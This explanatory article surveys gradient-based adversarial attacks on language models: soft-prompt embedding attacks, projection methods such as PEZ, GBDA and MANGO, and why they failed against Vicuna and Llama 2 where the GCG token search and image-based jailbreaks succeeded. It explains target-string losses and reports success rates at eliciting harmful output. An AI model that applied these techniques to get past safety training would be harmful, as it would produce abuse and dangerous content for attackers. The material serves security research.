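# Why adversarial attacks optimised in embedding space failed on large language models

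## What is an embedding attack, and why is text hard to attack by gradient descent?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, at each step giving a probability to every piece that could come next. An adversarial attack on such a model is an input built, usually by automatic search, to make the model produce output that its developer did not intend. Most of these attacks consist of text, but in an embedding attack the attacker adjusts the lists of numbers that the model first converts text into. Gradient descent, the standard way of minimising a function by repeated small steps downhill, works well on these numbers, and an attacker who can set them freely can easily steer the model. Converting the adjusted numbers back into text that somebody could type is much harder. Early methods for doing this, published between 2021 and 2023, worked on small text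 classifiers but had little success against large chat models. In 2024, a more careful version of the same approach found text that worked against a chat model.

### From text to vectors

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 65,000 for Falcon 7B, another open model. A program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary.

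A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which is a row with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. The model also has an embedding matrix *E*, in which each row is one token's embedding. Multiplying the one-hot vector *x* by this matrix, *e* = *xE*, gives the token's embedding *e*. In practice, as *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes, the software looks the row up in a table, which gives the same result.

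Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "rain", with the embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (−0.7, 0.1). The one-hot vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives (0.3, 0.8). The rest of the network can just as easily process (0.25, 0.85), the point halfway between "cat" and "dog", but no text produces that point because no token has that embedding.

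After the lookup, the network consists of multiplications, additions and other operations that have derivatives, so the whole model is a differentiable function apart from the discrete tokens at its input (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can therefore compute in one backward pass how the output would respond to a small change in each number of each input embedding. Training uses such derivatives to change the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

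### Why a pixel can be nudged and a token cannot

The idea of attacking a network through its input gradients comes from work on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered every pixel of a picture by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here *J* is the classifier's error on the correct label. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and the change made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel the photograph. They attribute this to small changes adding up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs and the average weight has magnitude *m*, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight raises the sum by ε*mn*. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by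 more than ε.

Pixels are discrete too, so the contrast with text is less obvious than it first appears. A stored pixel takes one of 256 whole values. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treated each pixel as a real number between 0 and 1 during optimisation and rounded at the end. Rounding degraded their attacks slightly. When they needed to restore the quality, they ran a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, and it never failed. Rounding does little damage because the permitted values lie in order along a line. It moves a pixel by at most half a step, or 1/510 of its range, so the rounded image is almost the same as the one the optimiser found.

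Tokens have no such order. Their numbering is arbitrary, so token 5,001 is not a slightly larger version of token 5,000. Any two one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, √2, so there is no small step from one token to another. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) met this problem in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* when they adapted the image technique to text, and they perturbed the word embeddings instead. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, and an adversary would presumably have no access to the embedding layer, so they presented the method only as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence against attackers. On a standard set of film reviews, one version cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

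We can still compute a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector by treating its zeros and ones as ordinary real numbers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this gradient to estimate which character of a text was most worth swapping. The estimate may be inaccurate because it relies on the slope at the current character, while a swap jumps to a different one.

An attack on a text classifier must also preserve the input's meaning. For images, a small numerical distance is a fair measure of whether two inputs look the same to a person. In text, a minimal edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "not". Attacks on chat models mostly avoid this requirement because the attacker wants a certain output and does not care whether the prompt reads as gibberish. The main obstacle is then the search for a prompt that works.

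### The attacker's loss

Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. The usual choice starts from a target string, the output that the attacker wants, and measures how improbable the model makes it. For a prompt *x* and a target of *H* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_H, Zou and colleagues define the loss as

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the negative log-probability of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it, so the loss is zero if the model is certain of every target token. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the attacker wants the reply "Bananas are blue", treated here as three tokens. If the model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.05, the string has probability 0.00001 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 11.5. If the attacker's changes to the input raise those probabilities to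 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the string has probability 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26.

Attackers use a fixed target partly for convenience. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, wanted chat models to produce any kind of toxic text. Optimising for that directly would have meant generating a full reply token by token and backpropagating through every step. Fixing the opening words reduces the work to one forward pass, and they found that a model which had begun a harmful reply would generally continue it. Zou and colleagues also target only the opening, an agreement that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for soup". They advise against targeting "Sure" alone, because a prompt such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would also make that word likely while abandoning the original request. A low loss therefore means only that the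 model will probably start its reply with the chosen words, and the attacker has to check separately whether the rest is what they wanted.

With this loss in hand an embedding attack is short to state. The attacker appends some vectors to the embedded prompt and repeats one update:

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L)

where α is the step size. This is the version in Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, who tried five optimisers and found signed steps the most stable. They update all the added vectors at once and set no limit on how far the vectors may travel. Nothing in the procedure keeps them near the embedding of any real token.

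### The size of the search

Zou and colleagues allow the attacker 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings. A computer testing a billion strings a second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

If the attacker replaces the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors, an embedding dimension of 4,096 gives 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers to adjust, but each backward pass computes which way to move all of them at once.

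Text is hard to attack by gradient descent because two strings that differ in one token need not have similar losses. An attacker can test any string exactly by running the model on it, but learns little from the result about which string to test next. Neighbouring images do have similar losses, so the slope measured at one is a good guide to the next. The difficulty with text doesn't come from the number of possible strings, since there are far more possible images. The Inception network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values, each with 256 settings, so the number of possible images has more than 600,000 digits.

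### Soft prompts, hard prompts and access to the model

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely optimised input vectors. The technique began as a way of adapting models to useful tasks while training very few numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze all the weights of T5, a Google language model, and trained only a few vectors placed in front of the input. Ordinary prompts are limited to a fixed set of embeddings, but these vectors could take any value. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt has only 20,480 numbers. On that model, soft prompts (100 tokens long in the standard setting) performed as well on a language-understanding benchmark as retraining the entire network.

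A hard prompt consists only of real tokens, so it can be written as text. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) notes that powerful optimisers work on soft prompts, while hard prompts can be reused on other models and work where the user has only a text interface. In the space of 81,920 numbers, the 10⁹⁰ hard prompts are isolated points, and nothing makes an optimiser that moves freely through the space stop on one.

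The kind of prompt an attacker needs depends on their access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries. Intermediate cases are gray-box. Language model researchers use "white-box" more loosely, for any attacker who has the weights and can compute gradients, even without knowing the training data. Every gradient attack described here is white-box in this looser sense.

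Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the tokenizer and feed vectors straight into the network. Schwinn and colleagues study this attacker, who can use a soft prompt directly. A customer of a commercial chatbot can submit only text. The service's tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, and the lookup table turns those into embeddings, so only rows of the table can reach the network. The customer doesn't control all of the text either, because the chat software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and Carlini and colleagues stress that an attacker cannot alter these. A third party who plants text in, say, an email that an AI assistant will later process also needs a hard prompt, even with a copy of the weights.

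Attackers can partly avoid the difficulty of attacking through text by using images. Many models that accept images convert them into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, so an attacker can change those vectors by adjusting pixels. Carlini and colleagues found such models easy to attack through images at a time when the available text attacks were failing on chat models.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

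Writing on this subject uses the word "transfer" for three different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

One meaning of "transfer" is that a method that works on small models also works on large ones. Guo and colleagues' algorithm fooled classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2, which are small by present standards. Testing for this kind of transfer involves running the algorithm afresh on a large chat model, without reusing any attack string found on a smaller one.

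An attacker can also transfer an attack from vectors to text by replacing the vectors of a working soft prompt with real tokens and running the same model again. If the loss jumps, the attack no longer works as text. The size of that jump is the projection gap.

In security research, "transfer" most often refers to moving an attack from one model to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a transfer attack as one that an adversary optimises on models they can access and then uses against a different target. Text attacks can transfer. Zou and colleagues, for example, optimised suffixes on open models and used them successfully against GPT-3.5. Soft prompts generally do not transfer, and often they cannot even be tried on another model, because the two models may use embeddings of different lengths.

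Soft prompts work poorly on models other than the one they were optimised on, but this cannot explain why they fail when converted to text, because the conversion takes place inside a single model, with one embedding table and one set of weights.

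## How did the first methods turn optimised embeddings into text?

Researchers used gradients to choose words well before large chat models existed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a small network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Their program picked a word in the review and computed whether each of the 128 numbers in its embedding should go up or down. It then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding best matched those directions, swapped it in, and repeated the process until the label flipped. An average of 9 changes in a 71-word review was enough to make the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews. However, the network had been trained on those reviews, and it classified only 78% of unseen reviews correctly before any attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018),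 in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, later compared a version of this method with several others and rated its success rate as low.

The input in this attack is real text at every stage. Later methods let gradient descent move the input away from real tokens, and they differ mainly in when and how they return it to real tokens.

### Projecting once, at the end

The simplest design runs gradient descent on the input vectors until the loss is low and only then looks for text. Each optimised vector *e* becomes the token whose embedding is nearest:

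Proj(e) = the token *j* that minimises ‖e − E_j‖

where E_j is row *j* of the embedding matrix. This is nearest-token projection. It needs no change to the optimiser and costs one search through the vocabulary per position.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) note that an earlier attack on text classifiers had worked this way. They tried it on a harder problem: making chosen keywords appear in the output of a network that condenses a news sentence into a headline. All 100 attempts failed. They attributed this to the distance between an optimised vector and the nearest real word.

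*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that the method replaces every token with a neighbour, whether or not the token matters to the classifier, and so produces incoherent text. This is a serious fault when the attack has to preserve a review's meaning, but it matters much less against a chat model.

### Projecting after every update

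Cheng and colleagues' remedy was to return to real words at every step:

e ← Proj(e − α∇L)

Cheng and colleagues added two penalties to the loss. One penalises each word whose embedding changes, which keeps most of the sentence the same, and the other penalises distance from the nearest real embedding. The attack then put a single chosen keyword into the headline for 99.8% of 1,000 news sentences, changing about two words in each. In a sentence about food shortages in North Korea, with "police arrest" as the target keywords, it replaced "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended", and the resulting headline reported a police arrest. Cheng and colleagues observe that the substituted words tend to occur alongside the keywords in the training data, so the attack worked partly by inserting related words. These results came from a small LSTM, an older type of network. Against a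 transformer, the design behind today's language models, the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower.

Researchers also used the same loop to tune prompts for useful tasks. One version, AutoPrompt-SGD, uses exactly the update above. FluentPrompt, introduced in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), adds random noise before each projection to help the search explore, and a penalty for unnatural text. Its five-token prompts performed about as well as AutoPrompt-SGD's and read more naturally.

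This loop can get stuck. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" is at (0.2, 0.9), "dog" at (0.3, 0.8) and "rain" at (−0.7, 0.1). If the prompt currently holds "dog", a gradient step of (−0.1, −0.1) moves the vector to (0.2, 0.7). The nearest token is still "dog", so projection puts the vector back where it started. The next gradient is then the same and the next step fails in the same way, so the search never reaches "rain", even if "rain" would lower the loss a great deal.

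A larger step size would let the vector reach a different token, but the right size depends on how far apart the tokens are. Wen and colleagues found that the loop worked only at certain learning rates, which varied by model. They used learning rates of 1, 3 and 10 for these two methods and 0.1 to 0.5 for their own.

### PEZ: a continuous vector behind the tokens

Wen and colleagues took their solution from research on quantised neural networks. To run a network on a phone, engineers often restrict its weights to a few permitted values, sometimes only −1 and 1, and training such a network raises the same difficulty. Li, De and colleagues (2017) point out in *Training Quantized Nets* that rounding the weights after every update may leave them stuck at their starting values if the updates are much smaller than the gap between permitted values.

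The established answer, from *BinaryConnect* (2015), is to keep a full-precision copy of each weight. The network runs on rounded weights, but the updates go to the copy:

w ← w − α∇f(Q(w))

Here Q(w) is the rounded weight and *f* is the training loss. Small updates now add up until the copy crosses the midpoint between two permitted values. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) gives another reason for the copy: individual gradient steps are noisy, and the noise averages out only if the steps are added up.

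PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts made EaZy", applies this to prompts. It starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and holds them as a continuous prompt *P*. Each round has three steps:

1. Project every vector in *P* to its nearest token embedding, giving a hard prompt *P*′.
2. Run the model on *P*′ and compute the gradient *g* of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous prompt: P ← P − γg, where γ is the learning rate.

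After the last round, PEZ projects *P* once more and returns the tokens.

In the toy example, the first update again moves the vector from (0.3, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.7), and the model receives "dog". This time the vector stays at (0.2, 0.7). The gradient at "dog" is unchanged, so the second update moves the vector to (0.1, 0.6). After the fifth update, the vector is at (−0.2, 0.3), where the nearest token is "rain". The model now receives "rain", and the next gradient is computed there.

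PEZ measures the loss only on real tokens, so any low loss it finds can be achieved with real text. But it computes the gradient at a real token's embedding and then uses it to update a vector elsewhere in the space. The gradient at "dog" may be a poor guide for updating a vector that has already moved towards "rain".

The theory behind the borrowed idea gives PEZ only limited support. Li and colleagues prove that the full-precision copy ends up close to the best solution, but their proof assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, and a language model's loss isn't convex. The proof also covers only the copy, and the rounded weights may keep flipping between values if the copy settles near a midpoint. In PEZ, the attacker discards the copy, which is the soft prompt, and needs the rounded version as the text.

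Li and colleagues also compared BinaryConnect with stochastic rounding on a non-convex problem, a one-dimensional loss with several valleys. Stochastic rounding rounds each weight up or down at random, choosing each value with a probability proportional to its closeness. They ran both methods for a million updates. As they reduced the step size, BinaryConnect's weights gathered at the lowest point, while those from stochastic rounding stayed spread out. Wen and colleagues use the name "stochastic rounding" for projecting prompts after every update, but projecting to the nearest token involves no chance. It matches deterministic rounding, under which the weights can stop changing entirely.

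Wen and colleagues first tested PEZ on images. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained to turn a picture and its caption into nearby vectors. Over 3,000 steps, PEZ searched for eight tokens whose CLIP vector pointed in nearly the same direction as a given picture's. The image generator Stable Diffusion then made a new picture using those tokens as the prompt. For a photograph of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt included "campfire" and "milkyway" among fragments that were not words.

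A separate, larger CLIP model measured how closely the new pictures resembled the originals. On 100 images from LAION, a collection scraped from the web, PEZ scored 0.697. A specialised tool that used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a bank of more than 100,000 phrases scored 0.707. AutoPrompt-SGD scored 0.689, and PEZ beat it by less than 0.01 on all four image collections. Accumulating the updates therefore helped only slightly on this task, at least once AutoPrompt-SGD's learning rate had been tuned.

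One demonstration of PEZ came closer to an attack. The image service Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph. PEZ found a prompt that still reproduced the picture without using the word.

The second test was text classification. PEZ placed ten tokens in front of each text to help GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, choose the right label:

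| Prompt for GPT-2 Large | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% |
| PEZ, no fluency penalty | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% |

PEZ matched the older methods on film reviews and beat them by more than two points on news. But on news, every method that had to end in real tokens scored over 15 points below the soft prompt. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because the best ten-token text may be worse than the best ten vectors. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to this and how much to the search failing to find the best text. An advantage of the text prompts was that they could also be used on other models. Film-review prompts found on GPT-2 Large, with a fluency penalty added, raised the accuracy of OPT, a model almost nine times larger,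 from 58.7% to 72.4%.

Partial success counts in both tasks. A prompt that captures half of a picture still gets a partial score, and a classification prompt that helps with some texts raises the average. Neither task required readable text, and the prompts were often gibberish. *BayesPrompt* (2026) still lists poor fluency as a shortcoming of the method.

### GBDA: optimising probabilities instead of vectors

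Two years before PEZ, Guo and colleagues avoided nearest-token projection with GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). GBDA uses a continuous relaxation in which each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities. Input vectors therefore can't move freely through embedding space.

For a text of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, the attacker keeps a matrix Θ with *n* rows and *V* columns. The softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, converts row *i* into the probabilities π_i. The model then receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings:

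e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij E_j

Equal weights on "cat" and "dog" give the halfway point from the toy example, and full weight on one token gives that token's ordinary embedding.

Plain gradient descent on Θ could settle on such a blend, which would leave the attacker with the old problem of turning it into a token. GBDA discourages blends by adding random noise and sharpening the result, a technique from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016):

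π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

Each g_ij is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log *u*) with *u* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Adding this noise to a row of Θ and picking the largest entry selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Picking the largest entry has no useful gradient, so the formula replaces it with a smooth version, and the temperature *T* controls how smooth it is.

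Suppose the row for one position is (2, 1, 0) for "cat", "dog" and "rain", and the noise happens to be (0.1, 0.8, −0.3). The sums are 2.1, 1.8 and −0.3. The weights then depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | cat | dog | rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At low temperature, almost every draw is close to a single token, which is a corner of the simplex, and different noise can produce a different token. The average loss over many draws is therefore low only if Θ works for the various near-tokens it tends to produce, not just for one particular blend. At high temperature, the gradients are smoother but the inputs look less like text.

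Yang and colleagues had used the same noise and weighted averages in 2018 against three small text classifiers, the largest with 11 million parameters. They trained a separate network to propose changes for a whole dataset, choosing replacement words from the 500 most common. Guo and colleagues optimise Θ separately for each text and allow any token.

GBDA starts from the text under attack. Θ is zero everywhere except at the original tokens, which get a value of 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. The loss has three parts. The first is a margin loss, which falls to zero once a wrong label outscores the right one by a set amount. The second uses a language model to penalise unnatural text, and the third penalises changes of meaning. Optimisation takes 100 steps, with ten noisy draws at each step.

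The attacker then discards the averages and draws ordinary tokens from the probabilities in Θ. A low loss on the averages doesn't guarantee that any given text will work, so GBDA draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that fools the classifier. Each text must also still work when it is entered as characters, because the tokeniser may split it differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokeniser may split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues computed all their results after re-tokenising the text.

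They attacked 1,000 texts per task. On AG News, which has four topics, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 6.6% and BERT's from 95.1% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell below 10% in almost every other combination of model and task. Texts drawn from a Θ optimised on GPT-2 also reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, although this took up to 1,000 draws per text.

### Decoding with a masked language model

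BERT was trained to fill in missing tokens. Its last layer, the masked-language-model head, takes the network's internal vector at each position and scores every token in the vocabulary. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, used this head instead of nearest-token projection. Their method, T-PGD, adds a small perturbation to the token embeddings, runs the result through 7 to 11 layers of BERT, depending on the task, and uses the head to decode the resulting vectors. By that depth each vector reflects the words around it, so the head can choose a token that fits the sentence, while nearest-token projection considers each position alone.

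If the decoded text fails to fool the classifier, T-PGD takes another gradient step from the perturbed vectors rather than from the decoded tokens. Small steps can therefore accumulate, as in PEZ, although PEZ computes its gradient at real tokens instead of at the perturbed vectors. A limit on the size of the perturbation keeps the search close to the original sentence.

The attacker took gradients from its own copy of BERT, trained for a similar task, and could see only the label that the victim classifier chose. When the victim was another BERT, T-PGD still changed the label of 97.0% of film-review sentences and 94.5% of AG News items, compared with 57.2% and 77.7% for GBDA. GBDA's rates were well below those Guo and colleagues reported, but in this comparison it also had no access to the victim's gradients.

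### Fixing tokens in stages

All the methods described so far convert every position to a token at once. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) argues that each conversion shifts the input a little and these shifts add up. Its method, MANGO, converts one position at a time and lets the others adjust.

MANGO uses softmax probabilities like GBDA's, but without the noise. It first optimises all positions for 100 steps. It then picks the position whose probabilities are most spread out and shortlists up to five tokens for it, favouring those that already have a high probability and lie in the direction indicated by the gradient. It runs the model with each candidate, fixes the best one permanently and re-optimises the remaining positions, with half as many steps as before. The cycle repeats until every position holds a real token. Converting the most spread-out position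 is likely to do the most damage, but early in the process many other positions can still be adjusted to compensate. In tests on ten film reviews, this order gave a lower final loss than the reverse.

They compared MANGO with GBDA and with a version that optimises the same probabilities but converts everything in one step. The victim was BERT, and the figures show its remaining accuracy, so lower is better for the attacker:

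| Task | Before attack | One-step conversion | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |

The texts came from BERT's training data, which makes them harder to attack than the unseen texts Guo and colleagues used. MANGO did better than GBDA on four of the five tasks, all except Yelp.

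Gaiński and Bałazy also tracked the loss during the attack, averaged over nine film reviews. One-step conversion reached the lowest loss of the three methods while the input was still continuous, but it had the largest rise when the input was converted to real tokens. GBDA's loss never fell as far but rose much less at the end. MANGO's loss jumped each time it fixed a token, then fell again, and finished lowest. The sample is tiny, but the experiment measures the projection gap directly.

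### Changing a label and dictating a reply

Even one-step conversion fooled BERT on more than half of the AG News items, while projecting once at the end had failed on all 100 of Cheng and colleagues' headlines. The models and the details of the methods differ, and so does the difficulty of the task. An attack on a four-topic classifier succeeds if any of the three wrong topics scores highest. It also starts from a complete, meaningful text and can change whichever words the classifier relies on most.

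Attacks on such tasks can often succeed without gradients. Yuan and colleagues replaced T-PGD's gradients with random noise of the same average size and kept the decoder and the repeated attempts. The attack still changed BERT's label for 47.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 97.0% when it used gradients.

Some of the successes may not be classifier errors either. Human judges agreed with the original label for 92% of unaltered film-review sentences but only 68% of those altered by T-PGD, which suggests that the attack sometimes changed the sentence's meaning. In one of GBDA's published examples, the classifier relabels a report on personal computer sales from science to business after "computers" becomes "consumers" and "Market" becomes "Index", and a human editor might well agree with the new label.

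Of all these tasks, Cheng and colleagues' keyword task is closest to what an attacker wants from a chat model. Their attack succeeded if all the keywords appeared in the headline, anywhere and in any order. It did so for 99.8% of the news sentences with one keyword, 96.5% with two and 43.0% with three. A target string such as "Sure, here is a recipe for soup" is stricter, because the model must produce every token in order from the first position. When the request is harmful, the attack must also overcome the model's training to refuse.

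## What happened when these methods were tried on large chat models?

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether GBDA could make a language model produce toxic text in the middle of an ordinary conversation. This task is much closer to attacking a chatbot than changing a classifier's label is. For comparison, they also ran ARCA, an attack that searches over real tokens throughout.

They attacked GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2 had no training for chat or safety. They describe LLaMA as a chat model without safety training, but they cite Meta's original LLaMA, which only continues text. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to hold conversations and avoid toxic replies. Their link for Vicuna leads to StableVicuna, a variant trained further on human feedback, so they may have tested that instead.

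Each test started from a harmless conversation between a user and an assistant, cut off after a random number of rounds. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message, either before or after the question, and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The marker that opens the assistant's turn always came after the attacker's tokens. An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

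| Model | GBDA, tokens before question | GBDA, tokens after question | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 16% | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | 1% | 10% | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 1% | 6% | 8% |

Both attacks worked better when their tokens came after the question, close to the start of the reply. The difference was largest for ARCA on LLaMA, where moving the tokens in front of the question cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Earlier tests of ARCA had let the attacker control the text immediately before the model's output, which makes the attack easier but isn't possible in a chat service.

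Carlini and colleagues call both attacks largely ineffective, which is true of GBDA on all three models and of ARCA on Vicuna, but not of ARCA on GPT-2. The scoring rule was also generous. One Vicuna reply counted as a success even though the swearing at the user was followed by an explanation that it was a joke.

In the table, GBDA succeeded in 16% of cases on GPT-2. GPT-2 had no training to refuse anything, so safety training can't explain the other 84%. GBDA had made a GPT-2 news classifier mislabel most texts, so making the model output even a few chosen tokens was much harder than changing a label, although the two teams' settings differed.

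### Were the models robust, or the attacks weak?

The low success rates on Vicuna had two possible explanations. The model's training might have made it robust, leaving little or no adversarial text that worked, or such text might have existed but the attacks were too weak to find it.

To distinguish between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues ran the attacks on problems they already knew had solutions, a method they adapted from earlier research on adversarial examples. If an attack often fails on such problems, its failure on Vicuna is poor evidence that Vicuna is robust.

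They built the problems by brute force, in three steps:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as one consisting of the word "Barack". GPT-2 almost always continues it with "Obama".
2. Put every possible sequence of *N* tokens in front of the text, or a million random sequences if there are too many to try, and record what GPT-2 produces each time.
3. Choose the least likely of these outputs as the target. For example, putting "The first name [" in front of "Barack" would probably make GPT-2 close the bracket instead of writing "Obama".

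The attack then had to find tokens that produced the target when placed in front of the same text. They chose targets with a probability of one in a million and gave the attacker between 2 and 20 tokens. They used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have cost too much. They also repeated the test with more tokens than the brute-force solution had needed:

| Tokens available to the attack | GBDA | ARCA |
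|---|---|---|
| Same number as brute force | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 times as many | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| 5 times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% |

The problems were built so that brute force solves all of them. ARCA failed to solve almost 90% of them, and GBDA failed on 97%. Even with ten times as many tokens, GBDA failed on more than 90%.

These problems may be harder than a real attack, because very few sequences may produce a one-in-a-million output, whereas many different prompts might make a chat model misbehave. The extra tokens partly offset this difficulty by giving the attack many more sequences to choose from. The test also involved no refusals and no chat model, so it shows that both attacks can miss working text, but not whether any existed for Vicuna.

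### Attacking the same kind of model through images

Carlini and colleagues then attacked chat models that accept pictures: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of which was trained on human feedback. MiniGPT-4's developers built it by connecting an image encoder to Vicuna, without changing Vicuna's weights.

Carlini and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for up to 500 steps, to make a target reply more likely. They set no effective limit on how much the pixels could change. They took the toxic phrases and the opening conversations from the same collections as in the text experiment.

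The attack succeeded every time on every model, and the changes to the image were small. Measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, they averaged 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the rest, but the average changes for the other models were only about three to five times as large.

The attack could also control longer replies. When a user asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, MiniGPT-4 wrote a polite complaint about noise, but with an adversarial image attached it wrote a page of abuse.

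Attacking Vicuna through images is in effect an embedding attack, because changing the pixels changes the vectors that the image encoder passes to Vicuna. Vicuna's safety training gave little protection against an attacker who could change these vectors continuously. When GBDA had to attack Vicuna through text, it succeeded in only 1% of cases.

Other researchers obtained similar results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks, reports relatively high success rates for images optimised by gradient descent. Images that only displayed the harmful request as text did poorly, which suggests that the optimisation mattered more than the use of an image. Zou and colleagues mention that they found soft-prompt attacks relatively trivial to construct, but they give no figures.

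Carlini and colleagues conjectured from their two results that a better text attack might be able to make an aligned model produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that harmful input vectors exist, and the brute-force test had shown that the available text attacks miss solutions. Neither result proves the conjecture, since a model could in principle be vulnerable to many vectors and still resist every possible text.

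### PEZ and GBDA on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues, whose team included Carlini and Nasr, confirmed the conjecture a month later with a token-search attack called GCG. At each step, GCG tries many single-token replacements and keeps the best. The team also tested PEZ and GBDA on two chat models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

They tested the attacks on two tasks, with 100 cases of each. In the first, the attacker wrote the whole 20-token user message and had to make the model output an exact harmful string. The strings in the collection averaged 16 tokens. In the second, the attacker added a 20-token suffix to a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counted as a success. They also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests together and tried it on 100 new ones.

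| Method and model | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Requests, one suffix each | 25 requests, shared suffix | 100 new requests, same shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, Vicuna-7B | 0% | 2.9 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| PEZ, Vicuna-7B | 0% | 2.3 | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| GBDA, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

GCG found text that made Vicuna output 88% of the target strings exactly and Llama 2 output 57%. PEZ and GBDA found no text that worked on either model, even though such text existed for most of the targets.

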